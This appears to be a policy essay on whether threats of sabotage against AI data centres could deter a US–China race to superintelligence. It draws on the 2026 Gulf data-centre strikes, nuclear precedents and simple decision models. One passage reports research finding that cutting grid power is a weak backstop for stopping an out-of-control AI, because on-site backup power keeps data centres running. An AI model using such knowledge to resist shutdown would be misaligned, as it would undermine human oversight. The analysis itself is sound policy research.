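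On April 6 Iranian state media reported that an American-Israeli strike had damaged a data centre at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) notes that the data centre supported Iran's AI platform. This is the closest reported case to an attack on a national AI project, but the strike also damaged a mosque and laboratories, and Israel had said it was attacking military facilities inside universities.

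In *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, Goldman (2026) counts at least five data centres that the United States and Iran attacked, including one in Iran. Some claims on both sides were probably propaganda. In April the Revolutionary Guards said they had hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but the Dubai government called this false (China Daily, 2026).

### How a training site differs

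The strikes show that a modern data centre is a large, fragile building, usually without air defences, that may take many months to repair. The same is true of the much larger sites where American and Chinese companies train their most advanced models. But those sites are deep inside nuclear-armed countries that are at peace with each other, while the Gulf sites were close to a country already at war. Iran's willingness to bomb data centres in the Gulf is therefore almost no evidence that China would bomb one in the United States.

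A cloud site also runs thousands of separate jobs, which can move to wherever there is room. A large training run may need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips connected by very fast links, and few other places have that many to spare. Losing a training site could therefore be harder to make up for than losing a cloud site of the same size. However, a training run can stop and later continue from where it left off, which some cloud work can't do. A bank that relies on a cloud site, for example, can't stop taking payments for a month.

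### Buildings and power

The time needed to replace a data centre depends on what the owner already has. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed its first 100,000-chip cluster, Colossus, in 122 days, but it already had an empty factory building to put it in. The developers of Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, began construction in 2025 and expected the first fifth of it to be running in 2026. Heavy electrical equipment can take longer to arrive than the building takes to construct, because manufacturers make much of it to order.

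Money is less of an obstacle for the largest companies. Stargate UAE's one gigawatt is expected to cost $30 billion, about seven weeks of Amazon's planned $220 billion investment in 2026. A company that lost such a site could probably afford to replace it, but would have to find the chips, electricity and a location.

Many data centres can also keep running if they lose their connection to the grid. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), examined whether American officials could stop an out-of-control AI system by cutting off its electricity. It concluded that the grid was "at best a weak backstop", partly because on-site backup power had kept data centres running when two recent events cut them off from the grid. A foreign saboteur would ignore the legal obstacles that American officials face, but the backup power would work in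 either case.

Backup power would not help much if the site itself were damaged. In the Gulf, firefighters shut off the backup generators along with the mains supply while they put out the fires. Backup generators need fuel, so they protect a site from a short blackout better than from a long one. Some companies don't install full backup for their training chips because a training run can tolerate an interruption.

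### Chips and chip factories

Chip manufacturing is far more concentrated than the data centres. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips that American companies design. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the chips' finest patterns, and three companies make almost all of the fast memory the chips need. None of their factories could be replaced quickly. TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024, even though it already knew how to make the chips.

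The concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan is of little use to a government that wants to stop one AI project, because installed chips keep working if the factory that made them closes. A long interruption in production would slow the growth of AI almost everywhere, including in countries outside the dispute, but a developer that already had enough chips could finish its training run. That developer might even gain from the interruption, because its competitors would find it harder to catch up.

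The supply of chips matters more if the saboteur has already destroyed a data centre, because the owner then has to replace the chips inside. It might take chips from its other sites, outbid other buyers or rent computing capacity from a cloud company. The head of an AWS partner firm, interviewed by Haranas, complained that people don't realise how scarce this capacity is. Scarcity makes recovery slower, but a government that considered the project vital could order other companies to give up their chips.

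### Model weights and the people who make them

A model's weights, the numbers learned in training, are the easiest part of AI infrastructure to protect from destruction. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which contain a copy of the weights and the other data needed to resume. A checkpoint is several times larger than the weights alone but still easy to store in another country.

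Suppose an attack destroys a site 100 days into a training run. A developer that sends a checkpoint elsewhere every six hours loses at most six hours of work, plus the time needed to find new computers. A developer that keeps every checkpoint at the site loses all 100 days. Similarly, AWS customers in the Gulf who had copies outside the region could recover, but those without them might not.

However, copies make theft easier, so a developer worried mainly about spies will keep only a few in closely guarded places, even though having many would protect better against bombs. Encryption reduces this conflict, but the developer must then ensure that the keys survive too. Theft also makes it harder for a government to eliminate a dangerous model, because destroying the original leaves any stolen copies intact.

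The skills needed to train a model are harder to copy than its weights, because some of them exist only as the experience of a few thousand people, many of whom work in a handful of cities. But these people can move and take their knowledge with them. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and within about two years they had released a model that competed with OpenAI's. They had to raise money, hire staff and write new software to do it, so a team that had lost only its computers would be in a much better position.

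### Building underground

At least one government is now considering hardening AI projects, though advocates of MAIM regard this as impractical and unwise. The UAE had planned a five-gigawatt AI campus covering ten square miles of Abu Dhabi, of which Stargate UAE is the first phase. Sources told Reuters that the campus would now probably become a network of sites around the country (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Officials were considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground construction, and might put computers holding military data inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

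Reuters could not find out how much these changes would cost or how long they would take. Chips account for much of the price of an AI data centre, so even a very expensive building might be affordable. For example, if the building, power and cooling made up $10 billion of the $30 billion price of a one-gigawatt data centre, and going underground doubled that $10 billion, the total would rise by a third. In a race, spending an extra year or two on excavation might be a bigger problem than the cost, because the chips would be that much closer to obsolete when they were switched on.

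Companies in the United States, China and Europe have already put data centres in old mines and bunkers. A site for training advanced AI would be harder to bury because it uses so much more power. A missile can sit in a closed silo until it is needed, but a one-gigawatt data centre has to take in a gigawatt of electricity and get rid of nearly all of it as heat the whole time it is running. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) points out that AI also depends on water and telecommunications, so a mountain can protect the chips without protecting everything they need.

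Philip Wray, who insures property for MSIG USA, told Goldman that little can be done to harden data centres against bombs and drones, so their owners rely on spare capacity elsewhere. That may be right for commercial sites, which have to earn a profit. It is less convincing for a national project that a government considers essential to its survival, since governments paid for missile silos that earned no revenue.

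### Training at several sites

Developers can also spread training across several sites. Training normally requires chips to exchange results constantly, which favours putting them in one place. But Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres in 2023, and in 2025 Microsoft announced that it had connected sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart, to work on the same training jobs. Both companies have fast private networks, and they wanted more chips and electricity than one site could provide, rather than protection from attack.

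Other methods reduce communication between sites. Google DeepMind researchers reported in a 2023 paper that they had used a method called DiLoCo to divide training among eight groups of chips, which worked separately for long periods and then combined their results. The models performed as well as those trained in the usual way, with 500 times less communication. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a similar method to train a model with ten billion weights on computers on three continents. The chips spent 83 per cent of the time computing, and at that rate training takes about 20 per cent longer than it would without any waiting. When all the chips were in the United States, they spent 96 per cent of the time computing, which makes training about 4 per cent longer.

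That is a modest penalty, but Prime Intellect used at most 112 chips at a time, around a thousandth of the number in xAI's first Colossus cluster. Its results show that the method works, but they don't show that it would work equally well for the largest models. Large companies' experience with multi-site training is more relevant, though they publish little about the penalty they incur.

Spreading a training run over more sites can also make it less reliable. If ten sites each have a 5 per cent chance of being down and the run needs all ten, it has only a 60 per cent chance of continuing (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). If it can continue with the remaining sites, losing one slows it by about a tenth. Prime Intellect's system allowed computers to join and leave during training, the property a developer worried about sabotage would want most.

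### American and Chinese exposure

Of the two leading AI powers, the United States is more exposed than China to an attack on a single data centre. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China would need about 14 sites like Horinger to match Colossus 2, so a Chinese project of that size would already be dispersed.

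The United States has more to lose at a single site, but China would probably take longer to replace its losses because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, the main American supplier. China's plentiful electricity would help it run new chips but not make them.

The estimate compares two sites, but a country's exposure depends on how much of its total computing is at each site and on whether its developers could share what remained. If SpaceX lost Colossus 2, it might lose most of its computing capacity, but Google and Microsoft would lose none of theirs. An attack on one company could therefore leave the United States well ahead of China and put the US government and other American developers on guard.

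### Delay and destruction

A rough formula connects these points. If a project loses a share *x* of its computing, needs *r* months to replace it and keeps working with the rest, the delay is

*x* × *r* months

This assumes that progress is proportional to computing power, that the project has copies of its data elsewhere, and that it would not have finished before the replacements arrived. It gives the following delays:

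| Share of computing lost | Replaced in 4 months | Replaced in 9 months | Replaced in 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 4 months | 9 months | 24 months |
| Half | 2 months | 4.5 months | 12 months |
| One of 14 equal sites | 0.3 months | 0.6 months | 1.7 months |

For MAIM, Delaney estimated the chance that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months. If replacing lost computing took nine months, the attacks would have to remove two-thirds of the project's computing to cause that delay. That might mean hitting one site if the project were concentrated, but ten if it were spread evenly over 14. The formula also shows how Chinese and American weaknesses could balance. An American project that lost half its computing for six months would fall three months behind, and a Chinese project that lost a fifth for 18 months would fall 3.6 months behind.

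In practice the delay could be shorter, because a company can move chips from serving customers to training, and its researchers can look for more efficient methods while they wait. It could be much longer if the saboteur attacked again during the repairs, as Iran did in Bahrain. Repeated attacks might hold a project back for years, but they would be a continuing campaign against another state's industry, a much larger undertaking than the single act of sabotage that the lower steps of MAIM's escalation ladder suggest.

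Sabotage is also much less effective once training has finished. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could run it are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those that could train it. An intelligence recursion would still need a great deal of computing for its experiments, so a saboteur could slow it down. But to prevent a model from existing, a rival would have to act before training ended, when even the developer might not know what the model would be able to do.

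## Whether a threat of sabotage would stop a racing state

Sabotage could delay an AI project by months or years, but the threat of it might still not persuade a government to give the project up. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, analysts at RAND, raised this objection in March 2025. They argued that a state would lose its AI programme whether it halted the programme or was attacked, so halting would have "essentially the same costs" as being sabotaged (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja). If they are right, a state has little reason to halt now to avoid an attack that might come later.

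### What the racing state stands to lose

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. A state gains *V* if its AI project succeeds. If rivals disable the project, the state loses *K*, the money and effort it has put in, and suffers any further punishment *D*, such as sanctions or attacks on other targets. If it doesn't race, it gains and loses nothing. When the chance that rivals disable the project is *p*, racing is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *p*(*K* + *D*) on average. The state therefore does better to race unless

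*p* > *V* / (*V* + *K* + *D*)

If *V* is 100, *K* is 10 and there is no punishment, the state should race unless it thinks the probability that sabotage will succeed is above about 0.91. If the punishment, *D*, is 90, that threshold falls to 0.5.

Without punishment, the threshold is high because a sabotaged state mostly loses a prize it would also have given up by not racing. Only *K* makes failure worse than never trying, and *K* is small compared with *V*. The threshold rises with the prize. If *V* is 1,000 and *K* is still 10, the threshold without punishment is 99 per cent. This is a problem for MAIM because rivals would attack only if they believed the prize was enormous, and the same belief gives the racing state a reason to carry on.

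The model so far treats stopping as free, and RAND's objection is that it isn't. It also assumes that sabotage ends the project and that nobody else wins the race. The thresholds change when these assumptions do:

| Assumption | No punishment | Punishment of 90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping costs nothing | 91 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Stopping costs 10, as much as losing the project | 100 per cent | 55 per cent |
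| Sabotage delays the project, leaving half its value | No chance is high enough | 67 per cent |
| The rival wins if the state stops or fails, which costs the state 50 | 94 per cent | 60 per cent |

The second row shows RAND's objection in its simplest form. If stopping would leave a racing state as badly off as being sabotaged, denial alone cannot make stopping the better choice, because the worst outcome of racing is no worse than stopping.

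The third row follows David Abecassis's argument, in an essay for MIRI, that sabotage would probably delay a project rather than end it. A state that was certain to be attacked but kept half the value of success afterward would still come out 40 ahead. Abecassis concludes that MAIM would have to rely on broader punishment. He reports that in war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both continued more slowly. He had not seen cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development in any game, though he acknowledges that the sample is small.

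Some considerations make the threat more likely to work. Governments are often more cautious than a calculation of averages implies, and Abecassis allows that a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter leaders even when the odds slightly favour racing. A government that feared losing control of its own AI would also value success less. With *V* at 20, the threshold without punishment is 67 per cent. But Abecassis points out that leaders who expect to be dominated if they stop may accept risks they would normally refuse.

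Deterrence depends on the punishment the racing state expects. If the state sees only a one in ten chance that its rival would carry out a punishment of 90, it should count that punishment as 9, which raises the threshold from 50 to 84 per cent.

### Slowing a project and changing its methods

Even if the threat doesn't stop the race, Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to slow the racing state by raising its costs, and to steer it away from an intelligence recursion. The model supports the second claim. Suppose that a recursion would be worth 100 and a slower project, with people directing the research, would be worth 60. Without sabotage, the state chooses the recursion. If rivals have an 80 per cent chance of disabling a recursion but only a 20 per cent chance of disabling the slower project, and a disabled project of either kind is worth minus 10, the recursion is worth 12 on average and the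 slower project 46. An 80 per cent chance of sabotage is therefore more than enough to make the state switch to the slower project, although the state would still pursue the recursion if its only alternative were to stop.

However, the threat gives the state a reason to choose the method that rivals are least likely to disable, which may not be the safest. If the state could hide a recursion well enough to cut the chance of sabotage to 30 per cent, the recursion would be worth 67 and the state would choose it over the slower project. The benefit that Hendrycks and Khoja describe therefore depends on how well rivals can see what a project is doing.

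The threat might also make the state hurry. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates the RAND critique and adds that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rivals attack may be able to prevent the attack. A government that expected sabotage next year might therefore cut testing to finish this year, even though MAIM is partly meant to reduce the risk of a reckless project losing control of its AI.

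### Whether the saboteur would be deterred

The calculation so far takes the chance of an attack as given, but a racing state with nuclear weapons may be able to reduce that chance by threatening to retaliate for sabotage.

In the earlier illustration of MAIM's escalation ladder, a physical attack did the saboteur 40 units of harm and worked 80 per cent of the time. A rival's success would do the saboteur 100 units of harm, so attacking was worthwhile if the chance of that success was above 50 per cent. Suppose that attacking also brings a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear war that would do 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm from attacking rises to 90, and attacking is never worthwhile, because an 80 per cent chance of preventing certain defeat is worth only 80. But if the government thinks that losing the race would be as bad as a nuclear war, the war also counts as 100, the same 5 per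 cent adds only 5, and the threshold rises only to 56 per cent. Much of the dispute about credibility is about how losing the race compares with nuclear war. The threat is believable to those who think the loser would face subjugation or extinction, but not to those who think it would face a stronger rival that it could still deter.

Mueller examines the problem from the defender's side in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks the American and Chinese nuclear arsenals strongly discourage large attacks on either country's infrastructure, because even a small chance of catastrophe is likely to be taken seriously. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This point is weaker for an attack meant to delay a single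 project that depends on a few large sites than for one meant to cripple a whole industry.

Mueller argues that an attack below some level of damage would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response, but neither side can be sure in advance where that level is. Limited attacks are also harder to deter by threatening to respond in kind, because a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI project to stop its rival's more advanced one. The leading state would then have to threaten something other than the saboteur's AI, and its rival might doubt that it would escalate over a damaged data centre.

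Secrecy makes small attacks easier still, since a government that expects to stay anonymous has little fear of retaliation. But Mueller notes that attacks subtle enough to hide may also do less damage. MAIM therefore faces a difficult trade-off, because the sabotage a government would most readily carry out probably wouldn't stop a determined rival, and any that might would carry the greatest risk of war.

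James Fearon argues in the same volume that a nuclear state can also answer a coercive threat on a vital matter by raising the risk of nuclear use. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could reject the MAIM arrangement by committing in advance to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear coordination.

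Delaney nevertheless thinks the United States would more likely than not back down if effective attacks had begun. He expects American voters to care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about achieving dominance, and both countries could do well under a negotiated slowdown. But a president might fear looking weak, and American officials might assume China was bluffing because so many of its past "final warnings" came to nothing. Delaney also thinks the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own. A Chinese threat would therefore need to come with a believable promise that China would slow down too.

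### Whether governments would think AI worth a war

All this assumes that governments see a rival's AI project as a mortal danger. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments would see it that way, or at least that they would be confident enough to act. Training an AI model is normal and legitimate, while firing missiles at a data centre is far outside accepted behaviour. For MAIM to work, governments would have to come to see the training itself as close to an act of war.

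Chinese leaders may have particular reasons not to sabotage American projects. Delaney observes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that the current kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr finds that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States go first, then copy the results and put them to better use. A government with that plan would want to spy on American projects and have little reason to destroy them. Delaney answers that even if China stole a model, it might not have enough computing power to compete.

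Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands are already paid to study their rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low. They also expect attitudes to change as officials grasp what superintelligence would mean, just as mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930, later became ordinary policy.

The first part of this answer is convincing about espionage and minor sabotage, which states can carry out without believing in superintelligence. It applies less to serious attacks, because political leaders would have to order those and live with the consequences. Leaders do not always attack even when they believe a rival's new weapon is a grave threat.

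### The American debate over China

In the early 1960s, American leaders debated whether to stop China from building an atomic bomb. According to the National Security Archive (2001), President Kennedy and his top advisers considered air strikes and covert paramilitary operations, and his aides discussed military action with senior officials from Taiwan. In January 1963, Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy told the head of the CIA that Cuba and the Chinese nuclear programme were the two issues foremost in the president's mind.

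That summer Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to explore whether the Soviet Union would help to limit China's programme. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, interpret the instruction as including joint military action if necessary, but Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, thinks Kennedy had no specific plan and was not really pressing for a strike. Nikita Khrushchev was not interested in helping.

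A State Department study, however, concluded that a Chinese bomb need not change American policy, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). Even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove the "basic asymmetry" between the two countries. The main military problems would still be border wars, probing attacks and support for revolutionaries. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, received the study favourably. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the following month.

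This case counts against the expectation that a great power will always act before a rival gains a decisive weapon. The United States had an overwhelming nuclear advantage over China, which had no bomb, and it still held back. Supporters of MAIM can answer that the study reassured officials because a few Chinese bombs would still leave the United States far stronger than China. They expect superintelligence to remove such an advantage, so a government that agreed with them might not be reassured. But American officials in 1964 could not be certain that their study was right, and they accepted the risk.

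### What the attack on Osirak achieved

Israel's attack on Iraq's nuclear programme is the best-known example of a government acting instead of waiting. Like MAIM's escalation ladder, it began with covert measures. In spring 1979, Israel sabotaged the core of Osirak, a French-built research reactor, while the core was in France awaiting shipment. France and Iraq continued the project, and on June 7, 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor near Baghdad before it began operating.

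Israel claimed that the raid had delayed an Iraqi bomb by at least a decade, and former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak later put the delay at up to 15 years. American officials credited the raid with sparing them a nuclear-armed Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

Reiter rejects this account in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*. He argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for a bomb. The CIA estimated that it could produce about one kilogram a year, while Israel estimated about eight. If a sophisticated bomb needs five kilograms, each bomb would have taken five years by the CIA's estimate and less than eight months by Israel's. Reiter thinks Iraq would have had trouble producing even the lower amount in secret. French technicians worked at the reactor all the time, and diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken some 1,200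 movements of highly radioactive rods. If the technicians had noticed, France could have cut off the fuel.

The raid may also have accelerated Iraq's efforts. Saddam Hussein released a leading nuclear physicist from detention and told him Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq hid and dispersed the new work, while staying in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the old reactor was in ruins.

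Jeremy Tamsett, who makes what Reiter calls the best-argued opposing case, thinks the raid caused a critical delay. Without the reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium instead of producing plutonium, and it had not overcome the technical problems by 1991. Reiter replies that other engineering problems would have kept Iraq from building a working bomb by then even if the reactor had survived.

Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor may have both strengthened Iraq's commitment to building a bomb and made the work harder. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) used new Iraqi sources and concluded that the raid set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and harder route. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer and Reiter disagree about how serious Iraq had been before the raid, since Reiter reports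 that Saddam ordered his scientists in 1979 to build a weapon. But they agree that the attack increased his commitment.

Iraq never finished the bomb because it invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the ensuing war, and inspectors then dismantled its programme. Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, thinks that Iraq could otherwise have had a nuclear capability by the mid-to-late 1990s. The value of any delay from the bombing therefore depended on a war that Israel had not planned. The years that MAIM is meant to gain would likewise be of little use unless governments used them to agree on something better.

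Attacks do not always provoke a larger effort. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in secret. Syria denied that the site had been a reactor and never rebuilt it.

### Stuxnet and the strikes on Iran

Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is the closest precedent for covert sabotage of a high-technology project. In 2009 and 2010 it damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Abecassis notes that it probably affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. American officials later estimated that the broader cyber campaign had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Sceptics pointed out that Iran replaced the broken machines and that its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that the attack might have helped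 Iran by alerting it to weaknesses it could then fix.

These estimates differ partly because each side makes a different comparison. Iran enriched more uranium in 2010 than in 2009, but it might have enriched even more without Stuxnet. By either account, the worm slowed the programme but did not persuade Iran to stop.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran openly. Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists, and American aircraft bombed three sites, including Fordow, an enrichment plant built inside a mountain. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon itself said in July that it was up to two years. Before the attacks, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and international inspectors could not establish afterwards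 where it was. Iran then suspended its cooperation with them.

Fields reports warnings that Iran might now draw the same lesson as Saddam and want a bomb more than before. Others thought the strikes had shown Iran that any attempt to build one would fail. Before it was clear which view was right, the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, beginning a much wider war.

The second campaign suggests that the first had not given the attackers the security they wanted. But the 2026 war is poor evidence about sabotage alone, because it targeted Iran's government and armed forces as well as its technology. Any delay or renewed interest in a bomb could therefore have many causes.

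### How much the nuclear record shows about AI

The record is biased because it consists of attacks, and an attack usually means that threats had already failed. It would not include a government that gave up a nuclear weapons programme, or never started one, because it feared being bombed. Still, Iraq and Iran persisted with their programmes for years after it was clear that Israel was prepared to sabotage them.

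Delay may also matter more in AI than in nuclear weapons. A bomb finished in 1995 would have been nearly as useful to Saddam as one finished in 1985, because it would have deterred his enemies at either date. An AI project aimed at dominance has to finish well ahead of its rivals, so losing six months could eliminate most of the benefit. In the model, that makes denial more effective than it appears in the third row of the table.

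On the other hand, AI companies already spend so much that an attack could hardly multiply their efforts the way one multiplied Iraq's. It might still turn a commercial race into a national project, with more secrecy and military protection and less concern for cost.

The largest difference is what the victim could do in return. China had no nuclear weapons during the debate of 1960 to 1964, and Iraq, Syria and Iran had none when they were attacked. According to The National Interest's *Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor*, Israel suffered no serious consequences for the 1981 raid because Iraq was busy fighting Iran. Iran did retaliate in 2025 and 2026, and even without nuclear weapons it disabled Amazon's data centres in the Gulf.

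The closest case involving two nuclear powers is the Soviet threat to China's nuclear sites in 1969. The threat brought China to border talks but did not stop it from building nuclear weapons.

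## What happens when rivals cannot see each other's progress

Soviet leaders who considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969 knew China could build a bomb, because it had been testing bombs for five years. A government that considered attacking an AI project would have to judge how close the project was to a breakthrough. A wrong estimate could lead it to start a conflict over a harmless data centre, or to hold back while its rival gained the dominance that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

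### Four obstacles to observation

In an August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM works only if the United States and China can follow each other's AI development closely. He expects this to be difficult for four reasons.

Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but they may be poor guides to progress. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data can matter as much, and satellites cannot photograph them. Arnold's example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending far less than American companies spent on their leading models. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. The example is weaker than it looks, though, because R1 roughly matched what American models could already do, and catching up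 is often cheap. MAIM is mainly about the first project to reach superintelligence, which would probably use all the computing power it could get.

Progress may also be too fast for observers to track. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described a possible "fast takeoff" to superintelligence lasting minutes, hours or days. Spies and inspectors could hardly report in that time, let alone give leaders time to discuss a response.

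AI development is also dispersed. Arnold counts at least a dozen American companies working on the most advanced models, and several more in allied countries, some with many sites. He thinks China can track American progress more easily than the United States can track China's, because American companies guard their secrets poorly, while Chinese companies have close ties to a state that watches its own citizens. Chinese companies release many of their models openly, but outsiders learn little from these about the models the companies keep back. If Arnold is right, China, which is behind in AI and so has more reason to attack, can also see its rival's progress more clearly. This should make mistakes less likely on China's side and more likely on the American side.

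Finally, espionage can itself cause escalation. A spy who can read a company's files to measure its progress can also copy them to catch up. A company that finds an intruder may not know whether the intruder meant to measure its progress, copy its files or prepare sabotage. Arnold also expects governments to spread false information that makes their projects look less advanced, since this lowers the risk of attack. Once rivals suspect this, evidence that a project is harmless no longer reassures them.

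### False alarms and missed breakthroughs

Arnold distinguishes two kinds of error. In a false alarm, American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was really preparing a national cloud computing service. In a missed breakthrough, they might fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory had found a much better model design.

Even good intelligence can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 5 per cent of rival projects are near a breakthrough. Intelligence analysts flag 80 per cent of those, and mistakenly flag 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 projects, the results would be:

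| | Near a breakthrough | Not near one | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

About 30 per cent of the alarms, 40 of 135, are true. The analysts judge most projects correctly, but harmless projects outnumber dangerous ones 19 to 1, so a small error rate on the harmless projects produces more false alarms than true ones. The analysts also miss a fifth of the dangerous projects.

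They could miss fewer dangerous projects by accepting weaker evidence. But if they flagged 95 per cent of the dangerous projects and 30 per cent of the others, just 14 per cent of their alarms would be true. False alarms become more likely when several countries are watching. If three governments each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a harmless project, and their errors are independent, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one of them will.

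Russia might be one of those governments. Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it can't otherwise compete in AI. A state in that position has little AI industry to lose if the victim responds in kind.

### Attacking on a doubtful alarm

A government might attack even if it knew that most alarms were false. In the earlier illustration of MAIM's escalation ladder, a physical attack cost the attacker 40 and worked 80 per cent of the time, and a rival's success would cost it 100. Attacking was worthwhile only if the rival's chance of success was above 50 per cent, so an alarm with a 30 per cent chance of being true would not justify an attack. But if the government thought a rival's success would cost it 200, the threshold would fall to 25 per cent. It would then attack on the same alarm, expecting seven in ten such attacks to hit a project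 that was not close to a breakthrough.

In the same illustration, the threshold for covert sabotage was only 5 per cent, so any alarm would justify it. Harmless AI companies might therefore suffer a lot of low-level sabotage.

The government could also wait for more information. Suppose it gets a second report, as accurate as the first but based on different evidence. If both reports flag the project, the chance that it is dangerous rises from 30 to 77 per cent. With a loss of 200 at stake, the government's average loss is 52 if it attacks at once and 59 if it never attacks. The average loss falls to 34 if it waits for the second report and attacks only if both reports flag the project, provided the project can't finish in the meantime.

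In this example, waiting is better unless a dangerous project has more than about a 64 per cent chance of finishing before the second report arrives. If the report takes a month and the final stage takes a year, a project at a random point in that stage has only about a one in twelve chance of finishing first. If the final stage takes two weeks, the project is certain to finish first. The government should therefore wait if progress is slow and attack if it is fast, even if its intelligence and its fear of losing are the same in both cases.

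In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that might tempt states to attack over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can at least match human abilities. In a passage quoted by Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, they conclude that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. Leaders who expect a decisive military advantage have more to lose if a rival wins, and rapid change makes it dangerous to wait.

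### Fear on both sides

The analysis so far has considered only one government's decision. Arnold worries about a "preemptive spiral" in which each government thinks its rival will attack if the rival believes that government is close to superintelligence, and concludes that it should attack first. This is Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack with another source of error, because each government has to guess both how advanced its rival is and how advanced the rival thinks that government is.

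The spiral applies less well to AI than to bombers, because a rival's means of sabotage would usually survive the loss of its data centres. A government that struck first to protect its own project would have to disable those means too, which could require attacking the rival's armed forces.

A frightened government could also respond by using its own AI too early. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a model of the race to AGI to show that this can happen even if each side can see everything the other is doing. A trailing state that learns its rival is about to succeed may deploy its own unsafe system to avoid losing everything. If the model is right, verification can calm the race early on, when neither side is close, but states may still rush to deploy near the end.

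For example, suppose that deploying an untested system has a 40 per cent chance of a catastrophe that does the state 100 units of harm, and otherwise lets it draw level with its rival without harm. If losing the race also does 100 units of harm, the state should deploy, because an average harm of 40 is better than a certain harm of 100. If the winner had credibly agreed to share enough of the benefits to reduce the harm of losing to 30, the state should hold back. The paper therefore recommends combining verification with some way of sharing the benefits of winning. Its result is a useful corrective to Arnold's essay, which treats poor observation as the main danger, because a government that can see it is losing may be more dangerous than one that is unsure.

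### Red lines and the speed of a recursion

Governments could reduce this guesswork by agreeing in advance on what would justify sabotage. Hendrycks suggests an intelligence recursion run by thousands of AI systems as one such red line. He expects it to take months and to be noticeable enough that rivals could disrupt it.

David Abecassis objects in an essay for MIRI that a recursion might finish before rivals could detect it and respond. Even if it took longer, he writes, waiting until one had started would be "as late in the game as one could possibly react". The same AI systems that write software for a company might be able to take over its research, so a government would have very little time to react between ordinary use of those systems and a bid for dominance.

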